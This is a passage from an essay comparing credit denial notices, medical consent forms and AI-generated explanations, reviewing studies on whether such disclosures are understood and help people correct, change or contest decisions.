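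Medicine probably relies less on boilerplate than its consent forms suggest. A surgeon can hand a patient a stock form and then spend 20 minutes explaining how the patient's diabetes affects his chances. Refused credit applicants seldom have a conversation like that and may get only the letter. A study of forms alone would miss the surgeon's explanation. It would also miss cases where a patient signs a thorough form after a few words with a doctor in a hurry. Menon and colleagues write that everyone on their team had signed a multi-page form at the dentist without reading it.

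Readability is also a separate matter from boilerplate. Researchers often measure it with a formula such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Risks include bleeding, infection and death" has six words and ten syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 6.4. "Three in a hundred of my diabetic patients need another operation" has 11 words and 21 syllables, which gives it a grade of 11.2. A hospital with an eighth-grade limit would accept the first sentence, which is boilerplate, but would have to rewrite the second, which gives the patient more information.

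The formula is more reliable for longer texts than for single sentences, but it doesn't measure whether the content fits the patient. Rewriting a form in plain language, whether a person or an AI model does it, may make the form much easier to read, which is valuable, but it will be just as impersonal unless the writer also has the patient's medical details.

### Why stock wording persists

Lenders have a legal incentive to copy Regulation B's wording. The law firm Hudson Cook's *Adverse action notices* says lenders should always consider the regulation's "safe harbor language" for stating reasons, which is wording that protects a lender that uses it properly. The CFPB itself has presented brevity as an advantage. Its *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* suggests that lenders using AI might find it useful not to have to say how or why a factor counted.

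Hospitals, by contrast, have an incentive to write longer documents. Patients sue over undisclosed risks, and listing a rare complication on the form takes only one line and may later defeat a claim. Menon and colleagues describe consent forms whose legal language seems mainly intended to free the hospital from responsibility. Some are so long that patients struggle to understand them, while others are too general to include much about the patient's own case.

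Stock wording is also cheaper. A lender that refuses thousands of people a month cannot have someone write each letter, and even choosing the right reasons from a list takes training and checking. Models with a thousand inputs make this harder, because somebody has to decide what to call each input in a letter, and the cheapest way to do that is to give dozens of them the same name.

Lenders often fail to check the quality of their notices. The car lenders had not tested their reasons until the CFPB told them to, and the Federal Reserve found weak monitoring and auditing even for a simple 30-day deadline. In the 2025 webinar, examiners recommended that a second person review every adverse action notice. The reviewer would catch phrases like "outside of risk tolerance", but would have to go back to the file to confirm the reason. In medicine, according to Menon and colleagues, the mechanisms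 for ensuring that patients understand are largely informal.

### Meeting the wording of a policy

Lawmakers could try to prevent boilerplate by requiring explanations that are clear and meaningful. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week attempt to write such a policy. A sociology student drafted rules for explaining AI systems, and a computer science student tried to comply with them. In the early weeks she also tried to defeat the rules by building a deliberately bad model and arguing that her explanation of it met the policy.

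One of her models predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She trained it on unbalanced data so that its predictions would be biased. She explained that the model relied heavily on age for patients over 50, but that age was not important for younger ones, because older people get sepsis more often. Her explanation was in plain English and gave a medical reason for the model's behaviour, but it did not mention the unbalanced data. Her colleagues sensed something was wrong, and their questions helped reveal the bias.

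Menon and colleagues, some of whom took part in the exercise, conclude that developers can easily comply with a policy's wording while going against its purpose. The exercise involved one student who was looking for loopholes, so it cannot show how often companies would do this. There is also some reason for optimism, because her colleagues could recognise a bad explanation before they agreed on what a good one was. Regulators might be able to do the same if they see the explanations and have time to ask questions.

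The policy's limits on form worked badly. To prevent long, off-putting explanations, the sociology student at one point allowed only three lines of 12-point type, and the computer science student could not fit in enough information. When he dropped the limit, her explanations became longer but easier to understand. The team came to think developers should test explanations on the people meant to use them. Their seventh-week draft was much more detailed than the early ones but still did not require proof that the explanations worked. They ended hopeful that others could write a practical policy, but did not recommend a final version of their own.

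The eye-screening experiments tested how a larger group would respond to a policy. In the first, 124 students each received one of six versions of the policy, which differed in length and in the purpose they gave for explaining. These differences had little effect, and many students ignored parts of the policy. In the second experiment, 70 students received the longer policy and were marked on whether they had followed it.

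Marking led the students to meet more of the requirements, but many explanations remained incomplete. Only 20% told patients which personal data the tool had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. The researchers judged that 86% of the explanations for patients required machine learning expertise, compared with 88% in the first experiment. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met the policy's required eighth-grade reading level. One student objected that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" instead of documentation.

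Marking did help in one respect. Students in the second experiment were more likely to explain how the tool fitted into a patient's care, especially in the handbook for nurses, because the policy made them write about limitations and how to report problems. A rule that requires specific information seems easier to enforce than one that requires clarity.

Companies may do better than these students, who had about eight hours for the task and no access to nurses or patients. A medical device company could hire people who know how to write for both. But the students did have some experience. In the course they came from, 63% of students had already done data science in research, an internship or a job. The researchers, not patients, decided which explanations were hard to follow, though patients would probably agree that raw pixel values are.

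### The case for uniform wording

Defenders of standard notices can reply that uniformity makes the duty to explain denials workable. Consumer Compliance Outlook points out that lenders can reduce costs by combining the notices that ECOA and the FCRA require. Standard phrases also make letters comparable. If three banks refuse an applicant for "excessive obligations in relation to income," she can see that they all gave the same reason. She might not notice this if each bank wrote its own explanation.

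Uniform wording also makes violations easier to prove. An examiner who knows that a bank refused someone because of her debts can quickly see that it ticked the wrong reason on the notice. The examiner would find it much harder to decide whether three paragraphs of original prose were specific enough. A better template would also fix many of the failures that examiners report, such as missing credit scores, without anyone having to write original explanations.

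This is a good defence of a shared vocabulary, but it does not justify sending everyone the same reasons. A lender that uses only printed phrases can still pass the boilerplate test if it chooses them according to each applicant's facts.

Lenders could also add the applicant's own figures to the standard phrases. They already do this with credit scores, inserting each applicant's score into a standard sentence. A letter could state that balances were too high relative to limits and add that the applicant was using 82% of her credit limit. The lender already has the figure, and software can insert it at almost no cost. The applicant would still not know what percentage would have been acceptable, and with a complex model there may be no single answer. But she would know what figure the lender had used and could tell at once if it was wrong.

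Surgeons would find it harder to fill in a personal risk, because they may have treated too few similar patients. If one of a surgeon's 30 diabetic patients has needed another operation, the rate is about 3%, and one more case would double it. The hospital's average may be a better estimate, even though every diabetic patient would then see the same number on the form.

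## Whether people understand what they are told

A surgeon can tell a diabetic patient that three in a hundred patients like him need another operation and still leave him uninformed. The patient may be too anxious to listen, or may not know whether three in a hundred is more or less than one in twenty. He may forget the figure by the time he gets home, or remember it and assume he won't need another operation.

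To use information, people have to receive it, read or listen to it, understand it, and remember it until they need it. Evidence about one of these steps is easy to mistake for evidence about another. A patient's signature on a consent form is good evidence that he received it, and the form's low reading grade level suggests that he could have read it, but neither shows that he understood it.

### The case against mandated disclosure

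In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) make the best-known argument that disclosure laws don't work. In just three US states, they found several hundred statutes that require disclosure. They criticize laws that require people to be given a standard set of information, which lawmakers choose in advance to help with unfamiliar decisions, such as picking a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. They argue that these laws usually fail, and that the failure is inherent in the approach, because lawmakers, disclosers and recipients would each have to do several difficult things well.

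For a disclosure law to work, lawmakers have to identify a real problem, judge correctly that information would solve it, and choose the right facts. They often start from a scandal, which may not be typical. Disclosure appeals to them because it costs the government little and hardly anyone objects. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders disclose the cost of loans, passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. After the next scandal, lawmakers require more facts, and they rarely remove any. Asking the public what to leave out doesn't help. In one survey, 83% of patients wanted to know about every serious side effect of a treatment, however rare.

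Those who must disclose information have to work out what the law requires, gather the facts and present them clearly, perhaps against their own interests. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen doctors' behaviour. European law requires medicine packages to include a leaflet listing every side effect, but a study of British leaflets found that 40% did not indicate how likely any side effect was.

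The people who receive a disclosure have the hardest job, and many never read it. One software company offered $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. People who do read a disclosure may struggle with the numbers. Researchers asked women with above-average literacy how often a coin would land heads in 1,000 tosses, what 1% of 1,000 is, and how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Only 16% got all three right, and 30% got none.

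Other people can read the words but lack the background to interpret them. Some mortgage borrowers thought a "discount fee" was a discount they would receive, when it was a fee they had to pay. In another study, people choosing a health plan took high rates of hospital admission for pneumonia as a sign of a generous plan, when the rates were a sign that the plan was failing to vaccinate its members.

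Disclosures also compete with one another for people's time. The professors imagine a man called Chris Consumer who reads everything companies and officials give him. By the end of breakfast he has read the warnings on his medication, his vitamins and his toaster's cord, and has no time left for his newspaper. Lawmakers consider each disclosure by itself, so nobody takes responsibility for the total.

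The argument is strong largely because a disclosure has to succeed at many steps. If there are six steps and it has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each, it will succeed at all six only about 26% of the time. In practice, someone who reads a disclosure carefully is also more likely to understand and remember it, so the true figure would probably be higher.

Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his later book with Schneider, concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, told policymakers to decide which problems really need regulation and then what kind would help.

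Consent forms fit the professors' description well, but credit denial notices fit it only partly. The notice comes after the decision, and its reasons should differ between applicants. The recipient has just been refused credit, so she has a better reason to read it than Chris has to read the disclosures for his toaster. A notice she doesn't understand may still deter discrimination, but it can't serve Congress's other two purposes.

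### Whether failed disclosures condemn the rest

Critics mostly accept that many disclosure laws fail, but they don't think this discredits the others. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the professors ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, New York University law professor Bubb (2015) agrees that long documents written for careful readers often fail, and expects that an honest comparison of costs and benefits would lead to the repeal of many disclosure laws. But the book proposes a presumption against all such laws, comparing disclosure to bloodletting, which doctors were right to abandon even when they had nothing better. Bubb thinks regulators should instead judge each disclosure on the evidence, because some have worked.

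Restaurant hygiene grades are one example. After Los Angeles made restaurants display them, food-borne illness fell by 20%, according to one study. Another study found no health benefit from similar grades in San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and in New York a restaurant's score one year poorly predicted its score the next. The professors conclude that accurate grades are hard to produce. Bubb asks what Los Angeles did differently, and notes that the study of the other two cities recommended ways to improve their inspections.

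The two sides also disagree about what counts as a successful disclosure. As Bubb describes the book, the professors accept that some disclosures improve people's understanding, but say people still don't understand enough to decide well. Bubb asks whether a disclosure does enough good to justify its cost, which is an easier standard to meet.

Some disclosures change behaviour even though people understand no more than before. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average purchase had 6% fewer calories. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when they explained what they had bought. The counts may have worked mainly as a reminder to think about calories.

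That helps a health department but does little to justify informed consent. A warning that frightened a patient out of an operation would change his decision without serving his self-determination, and it might even leave him less well informed. Bubb calculates from survey data that only 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets raise people's estimates of the risk, so they would tend to make the other 58.5% less accurate, even if they saved lives.

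Testing a disclosure before requiring it could help address the professors' complaints, but Bubb warns that laboratory tests do not reliably predict how people will respond in real life. Bubb also warns that regulators seldom run field tests or check the results afterwards.

### What doctors say and what patients take away

Medicine is a good place to test the professors' claims, because researchers have studied informed consent for decades. They have found that doctors often leave out much of the information. In *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice*, Braddock, Edwards and colleagues (1999) analysed 3,552 decisions in recordings of 1,057 visits to 124 family doctors, internists and surgeons.

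The researchers expected doctors to discuss more complicated decisions more fully. For a routine blood test, the doctor only had to say what it was for and either ask the patient's opinion or invite the patient to share in the decision. For a new medicine, the doctor also had to cover the alternatives and their pros and cons, and check that the patient understood. For a complex decision, such as one about surgery, the doctor had to discuss the uncertainties as well.

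Only 9.0% of the decisions met the standard. Among the simplest decisions, 17.2% met it, but none of the intermediate decisions and only one complex decision did. Doctors explained the nature of the decision 71% of the time but checked the patient's understanding only 1.5% of the time. The rarity of that check explains much of the result, since no intermediate or complex decision could pass without it.

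The standard was not very demanding. The researchers gave credit for any mention of a topic, however brief, and "Does that make sense to you?" counted as a check of understanding. But the recordings date from 1993, and half the doctors had two or more malpractice claims against them. The people who coded the recordings also agreed poorly on whether a doctor had checked understanding. And some doctors may have explained a treatment at an earlier visit, which the recordings would miss.

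Patients also forget or misunderstand much of what doctors tell them. According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, studies of informed consent repeatedly find that patients remember about a third of the basic information when asked open questions and about half when given multiple-choice ones, though lucky guesses may explain some of the difference. In a large study of breast cancer patients, fewer than half understood the survival rates and fewer than a fifth understood the recurrence rates, though the patients considered both important.

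The professors collected this evidence before 2010 to support their own case, but later research on cancer is not much more encouraging. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) studied 1,193 patients with lung or bowel cancer in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*. Chemotherapy could extend these patients' lives by weeks or months and might relieve symptoms, but it could not cure them. Yet 69% of the lung patients and 81% of the bowel patients did not understand that a cure was not at all likely, according to Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Advanced cancer patients overoptimistic about chemotherapy's ability to cure, study finds*. This measure is strict, since a patient who thought a cure was just unlikely would presumably count as mistaken.

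Other studies have produced very different figures. *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* reports that 74% of patients with advanced cancer in several Spanish hospitals were wrong about whether treatment could cure them. In the much smaller study *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, 21% of patients and 36% of their family caregivers expected a cure. *Relevant Study*, a survey of people with advanced pancreatic cancer, found that most patients knew the aim was to control the disease or manage symptoms. So it is possible for most patients to understand a very bad prognosis.

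It is harder to say why so many others don't. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* lists three possible reasons: poor communication, a choice not to believe that the disease is incurable, and optimism as a way of coping. Only the first is clearly a failure of disclosure. For example, a doctor may say the cancer is "responding" to treatment, and the patient may think this means he is being cured. The doctor could correct that by asking him what he thinks the word means. But a patient who understood the prognosis and prefers to hope may give a researcher the same answer, and explaining the prognosis again might only distress him.

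Patients may also understand the information but not use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that patients rarely change their minds after a consent discussion, and that many have decided before it starts. They see this as another sign of failure. But changed minds are a poor measure of informed consent, because a patient who hears that an operation carries a 1% risk of paralysis and still wants it has made an informed choice.

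### How much a better explanation helps

Researchers have occasionally tried explaining information to patients far more thoroughly than a busy doctor could. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, researchers tried to teach patients how their health plans paid doctors. They posted the information to patients, then telephoned them to ask simple quiz questions and repeat the main points. Patients learned a great deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly.

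The professors treat this study as proof that even dedicated efforts disappoint. But patients knew much more at the end than at the beginning, so it is also evidence that quizzing and repetition work. The researchers called their methods impractical, so it is unclear how much of that gain a doctor could achieve with a few minutes of quizzing and repetition.

In a 2001 study of patients who had joined cancer trials, many did not realise that the treatment was unproven, that it might carry extra risk, or that they might not benefit from it. Such patients ought to be unusually well informed, because an ethics committee approves the consent form and they have urgent reasons to study it. Many in the study had also consulted other sources and had help from family or friends.

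Plainer language helps only up to a point. The professors estimate that a carefully simplified guide for prostate cancer patients, written at a seventh-grade reading level, would still be too hard for about half the population. Simple wording can also be longer than technical wording. One attempt to simplify the warning that American police give suspects about their rights put several of those rights into a single 32-word sentence.

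Studies of that warning suggest that doctors could easily find misunderstandings by asking patients to put what they are told into their own words. Researchers read each right aloud to people in custody and immediately asked them to restate it in their own words. Only 38.5% understood even the easiest versions well. The researchers would have learned much less by asking whether the rights made sense. In related work, a group of college students said they knew their rights, but nearly all of them wrongly believed that any confession would cancel their right to a lawyer.

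A surgeon who asks a patient "Does that make sense to you?" invites him to say yes. If she instead asks him to describe in his own words what could go wrong, she checks his understanding directly and will hear any mistake in time to correct it. This takes longer, and an anxious patient may feel that he is being tested.

### Notices tested on their readers

Tests of credit denial notices on the people who receive them are hard to find. If nobody has run one, American lenders have been sending these notices for about fifty years without evidence that applicants understand them. The judge in Sara Higgins's case had no such evidence when deciding whether the phrase "type of bank accounts" was clear enough.

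The nearest comparison is a test of the notices that banks send customers about sharing their personal information. Seven federal agencies sponsored the research. *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) reports on interviews with 1,032 people in shopping centres in five parts of the country.

The interviewers showed each person notices from two invented banks, asked which bank they would choose and why, and then repeated the exercise with a third bank in place of one of the first two. The banks differed in how much information they shared and in whether customers could opt out of some of the sharing.

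Each person saw only one of four styles of notice. The first had a table of all the common kinds of sharing, showing which the bank did and which the customer could stop. The second gave the same information as a bulleted list. The third imitated the notices banks were then sending, and the fourth consisted only of sample clauses from the agencies' regulations.

| Style of notice | Chose the bank that shared less and gave a true reason | Gave a reason with no basis in the notice | Accuracy on sharing after opting out | Found that they could telephone to opt out |
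|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 40.6% | 16.5% | −0.1 | 66.9% |
| Bulleted list | 21.1% | 22.6% | −0.6 | 66.3% |
| Typical bank notice | 12.0% | 29.8% | −1.0 | 72.5% |
| Official sample clauses | 25.9% | 15.1% | −0.5 | 84.2% |

The first two columns of figures come from the first pair of banks. The accuracy score combines both pairs and ranges from −2 (every answer wrong) to 2 (every answer right). "Don't know" counts as zero.

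People who saw the table were more than three times as likely as those who saw a typical bank notice to give a sound reason for choosing the bank that shared less. But even they were wrong slightly more often than right about which bank would share more once they had opted out of everything they could. The sample clauses were much shorter than the other notices, which probably made the telephone option easier to find. So the best design depends on what the reader needs to do with the notice.

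Some people also chose a bank because it offered more chances to opt out, even though it would share more of their information after they had used them all. Only 17% of them liked the idea of banks sharing information with outside companies, compared with 32% of those who chose a high-sharing bank for other reasons or gave no reason. Levy and Hastak conclude that many probably thought, mistakenly, that more opt-outs meant less sharing.

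Readers rated all four styles about equally clear and easy to use. If the agencies had asked people only whether the notices were clear, they would have missed the difference between 12.0% and 40.6%.

Levy and Hastak think the table helped because it let people see what their own bank did in the context of everything a bank might do. Similarly, someone who reads "length of residence" in a credit denial letter may not know what else the lender considered. The CFPB's full checklist with a few reasons ticked might help her more than a letter that lists only the reasons that applied to her, though it would still not tell her how long the lender wanted her to have lived at her address. The comparison also shows that official sample wording can be better than what companies write for themselves and still be far from the best available.

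People could understand credit notices better or worse than these results suggest. People in the shopping centres had to look at the notices because an interviewer was waiting for an answer, whereas many people throw real privacy notices away. But someone refused credit cares more about the letter than a shopper cares about a notice from an imaginary bank.

Researchers could test denial letters in much the same way, by showing people a letter and asking which facts had counted against the applicant, in which direction, and whether the lender or the credit bureau had made the decision. The question about direction would be especially useful because lenders need not say how a factor counted. Readers have to rely on their own assumptions, as the people who misread the pneumonia figures did.

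Such research would also show whether one letter can suit everyone. Harvey (2014), in *Opening Schumer's Box*, argues that Congress designed its credit card disclosure rules for a generic consumer, without rigorous evidence of how real consumers behave. Harvey wants card companies to tailor disclosures to groups of customers, using characteristics such as race and gender, but ECOA restricts lenders' use of that information. Lenders could avoid this conflict by adding each applicant's own figures to her letter.

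### Lay readers and AI explanations

An explanation of an AI system's output can make people rely on the system more without helping them understand it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to act as lenders and decide on eight loan requests. Some got no help. Others saw an AI system's prediction, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation: similar past cases, the factors that mattered, a rule, or a counterfactual, which is a change that would have led to a different prediction, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan.

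Listing the factors, the closest of the four to a credit denial notice, did not make people's decisions more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy overall, even though people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort. That is useful for a bank's staff, but part of the gain was that people relied on the AI more, which they can do without knowing how it works. They also relied on it more when it reported high confidence, although a confidence figure explains nothing about the applicant.

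Relying more on an AI is harmful when it is wrong, and no style of explanation has been safest in every experiment. Cau and Spano describe an earlier experiment on stock trading in which people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when it showed them similar past cases than when it gave factors or rules. In another experiment, on predicting people's incomes, similar cases made participants more accurate when the AI was right, while lists of factors tended to make them follow it too readily when it was wrong.

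These participants were judging other people's applications, so the results apply more directly to loan officers than to refused applicants. Asking people whether an explanation is clear isn't enough to establish that they understand it. Readers of the privacy notices gave good and bad ones similar ratings, and the loan participants did better with the explanations they found harder.

People's preferences are also not a reliable guide to which explanations they understand. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) studies "even if" explanations. For example, a woman who is refused a $70,000 loan might be told that the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for only $10,000. This tells her that the amount was probably not the main problem, but it doesn't tell her what was. To find the missing factor, the paper's method changes the amount in small steps, tracks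 how much each factor contributes to the prediction, and names the one whose contribution grows most as the amount's contribution shrinks. In her case, that might be her credit score.

People in the user tests preferred the longer explanations, which is unsurprising because the short ones leave an obvious question unanswered. To find out whether an applicant had understood, a researcher would need to ask her why the bank refused the loan and whether requesting a smaller one would have helped, and check her answers against the model.

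## Whether an explanation helps people correct, change or contest a decision

A lender sends a woman a letter saying it refused her credit because her card balances are too high relative to her limits, and she understands it. She may think the lender has the wrong figures. She may accept the figures and want to know how to get approved next time, or still think the lender was wrong to refuse her. One letter is unlikely to help with all three, because each requires different information.

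| What the person wants to do | What they need to know | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | The data behind the decision | Whoever holds the faulty data |
| Change the outcome (recourse) | Which changes would be enough, and what must stay the same | The person |
| Contest the decision | The standard the decision-maker applied, and evidence that the decision did not meet it | A reviewer who can reverse it |
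| Refuse beforehand | The risks and the alternatives | Nobody else |

Patients have a great advantage because they can refuse surgery before it happens. They don't have to find out how the surgeon arrived at the recommendation or persuade anyone to reconsider it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that people who seek recourse and people who contest a decision start from opposite beliefs. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she is currently a poor risk and tries to become a better one, while an applicant who contests a denial thinks she would have repaid the loan. If her credit report lists a stranger's debts, advice on paying them off doesn't help her and could lead her to pay money she doesn't owe.

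To contest a decision, people also need someone who is required to consider their challenge. American health insurers must generally let patients appeal a refusal to pay for treatment, and an outside reviewer can overrule the insurer on many medical questions. ECOA gives credit applicants no such appeal.

### Finding and fixing errors

For its *Report to Congress* (2012), the Federal Trade Commission measured how often credit reports contain errors that matter. With a researcher's help, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from the three national credit bureaus. They then disputed entries that looked wrong and could affect their credit scores. FICO, the company behind the best-known scores, calculated how much the corrections changed people's scores.

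The FTC reported that 262 of the 1,001 people (26%) disputed something in their credit reports, and the bureaus changed at least one entry for 206 of them. The changes affected a score for 129 people (13% of the whole group). Most effects were small, but 52 people (5.2%) moved into a better risk category, which could get them a cheaper car loan. About one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

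The bureaus changed every disputed entry for 97 of the 262 people, only some for 109, and none for 56. The study cannot show how many of the rejected disputes were justified, because it counted an error as confirmed only if the bureau changed the entry. Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, though they resembled the rest on most things that affect credit scores. They mainly disputed entries that hurt them, so the study provides little evidence about errors in people's favour.

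Applicants are much less likely to find and correct errors without a researcher's help. The FTC also describes a 1992 study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which the credit bureaus' trade association commissioned. Of the people who were refused credit, only 8% asked for their report and 2% disputed something in it. Lenders reversed about 0.24% of the refusals. The FTC's economists treated this as the share of refusals that errors had caused, but it is closer to a minimum, because the 92% who didn't ask may also have had errors in their reports.

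The two studies covered different people and measured different outcomes, so the gap between their results is not an estimate of unnoticed errors. Reports are also easier to get now than in 1992. Still, a notice cannot lead to a correction if the recipient never asks for the report. Even people who spot a mistake may not dispute it. In an industry-funded 2011 study, participants who checked their reports on their own thought 19.2% of them contained an error but disputed only 12.7%.

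A stated reason can also direct an applicant to the right part of her file without revealing what is wrong with it. Using data from 1999, Federal Reserve researchers found that about a third of open credit card and similar accounts had no credit limit on record. Scoring systems reportedly used the highest past balance instead. Imagine a woman with one card, a $10,000 limit and a balance of $3,000, who has never owed more than $4,000. She is using 30% of her limit, but her score would treat it as 75%. A letter blaming her high balances would faithfully report what the model scored, and she might spend months paying off debt when the bureau only needed to add the missing limit. If the letter gave the 75% figure, she could see the problem at once. (By 2003, the share of accounts without a limit had fallen to 14%.)

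### Advice that changes more than one thing

An explanation can help an applicant get a different decision only if the lender knows things that aren't in her file. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) criticise explanations that pick out a few factors, whether in a credit denial notice or in a counterfactual such as "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved you". They argue that such explanations are useful only if each factor is something the applicant can act on, she can change it without affecting the others, and the lender can tell which changes are realistic for her.

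In one example, a man could get a loan either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for six more months. If the lender tells him only about the income, he may move to a better-paid job. That would reset his length of employment to zero, and the lender could refuse him again. If he instead waits for a pay rise in his current job, his income and length of employment both increase, so he needs a rise of less than $5,000.

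The lender also has to decide which of the two changes is easier. It might compare them by how much each factor varies among the people in its data. One lender could find that $5,000 of income is equivalent to a year in the job, while another with different data could arrive at $10,000. Neither figure reflects what would be easier for this man, who may have a sick child or an offer from another employer.

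The same problem arises with ordinary advice to reduce balances. Suppose a woman has had one card for 15 years, with a $6,000 limit and a $2,000 balance, and another for three years, with a $4,000 limit and a $3,000 balance. After the refusal, she saves $2,000, pays off the older card and closes it so she won't be tempted to use it.

| | Owed | Total limits | Share of limits used | Oldest open card |
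|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5,000 | $10,000 | 50% | 15 years |
| Pays off the older card and closes it | $3,000 | $4,000 | 75% | 3 years |
| Pays off the older card and keeps it | $3,000 | $10,000 | 30% | 15 years |

She owes less than before, but she now looks worse on the factor the lender named. If the model counts only open accounts, she has also cut her credit history from 15 years to three. The letter did not warn her of this, because her long history had counted in her favour and so was not a reason for refusal.

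This case supports the argument of Barocas and colleagues but also suggests a partial remedy. The stated reason was accurate, and one more sentence advising her to keep her older cards open would have prevented the damage. Lenders could easily warn applicants about common mistakes like this one, though they could not foresee every plan an applicant might make.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old who must raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000 to get a loan. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 and have a higher income when she reapplies. She assumes that neither change will hurt her application and that a balance above $14,000 would also be fine. If the lender uses a complicated model, these assumptions may be wrong.

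Under their proposal, the lender would work out how far an applicant's circumstances could change before its advice stopped being valid, and would tell her on a card. Their sample card comes from a simple model trained on old German credit data. The advice on it is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, but this works only if the applicant does not open a current account, a condition hardly anyone would guess. The card also lists a new job or another dependant as changes that could alter the result. A card full of such conditions would be less encouraging than plain advice, but it would show the applicant how little she could rely on the advice.

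A lender's advice to a rejected applicant may no longer help if the lender replaces its model before she reapplies. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat the advice as a promise, so that anyone who followed it would get the loan even under a new model. Lenders would then have to honour advice they gave before a recession. Having the promise expire after a year would limit the lender's risk, but it would not help an applicant who needed two years to save.

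The lender's interests can also shape the advice. A lender might tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning that paying off some debt would get her a cheaper one. It might also name only the factors that are easiest to change, and so hide the fact that something she can't change weighed most, which would matter more if she wanted to contest the refusal.

### Correct one problem, get refused for another

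Many public benefits have several rules, any one of which can disqualify an applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has assets above the $100,000 limit and a home suitable to live in. Either fact disqualifies the family. When the language model Gemma-4-12B was asked to explain the refusal, it mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and applied again, the housing agency would still refuse it because of the home.

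Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to computer systems. The programs could check whether changing the facts in an explanation, but not the request itself, could reverse the refusal. In six of the seven systems, when a request failed on two or more separate grounds, correcting only one of them almost never reversed the refusal.

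Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations. When there were several grounds for refusal, the best commercial models cited enough facts to make approval possible in 92–99% of cases. Open models ranged from 23% to 97%, and the smaller ones mostly did worse. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were at least four grounds. Adding a sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all the open models that had been below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

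These figures overstate the models' performance, because an explanation passed if any change to the facts it cited would work, even a change it did not suggest. Arunkumar also asked three of the smaller open models to tell people exactly what to change, and ran the programs again with those changes. Only 17–21% of the explanations led to approval.

Checking whether an explanation's reasons are true does not show whether acting on them would work. When Arunkumar had other language models rate the explanations, they gave 84–89% of them at least four out of five for correctness, and whether acting on an explanation would work made little difference to its rating. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna rated an explanation that would work above one that would not about 97% of the time. Anyone who tests explanations only for accuracy could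 therefore approve a system whose explanations lead people to try again and be refused again.

The study used invented cases, so it does not show how often real applicants are denied on several grounds. In many of its benefit cases with several grounds, from 45% for food assistance to 86% for public housing, nothing the applicant could reasonably change would have helped. These applicants need to know that reapplying is pointless, and Arunkumar did not test whether the models' output would make this clear.

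In credit scoring, by contrast, a large improvement on one factor can make up for a weakness on another. But a lender that automatically refuses anyone who has a bankruptcy or whose income is below a minimum has the same problem as the housing agency. Regulation B's ban on leaving out a principal reason helps in such cases, because an applicant who knows about only one of the two rules may spend a year trying to meet it and still be refused under the other.

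### What borrowers did when they saw their scores

Simple feedback can change what people do even if it contains no good advice. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) studied more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student loan company. From June 2015, all of them could see their FICO scores on its website, along with two stock reasons for the score. The researchers randomly chose about 90% to receive emails every three months telling them that their scores were available.

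After a year, 21.4% of the people who got emails had looked at the page, about 8 percentage points more than in the group without emails. The emails reduced the share of people with a payment at least 30 days late by 0.7 percentage points, from 17.5%, and raised the average score by 0.7 points. Those effects are small because most people never looked. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, then among the people persuaded to look, doing so cut the share with a late payment by 9 percentage points and raised scores by about 8 points.

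The stock reasons probably weren't the main cause of the drop in late payments. Late payments fell even among the 30% or so of borrowers whose reasons gave them nothing to act on, such as how long they had held their accounts. In a later survey, people who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but they were no better at identifying which habits help or harm credit, which most respondents already knew. The survey is weaker evidence than the payment records because only 3,511 people answered it.

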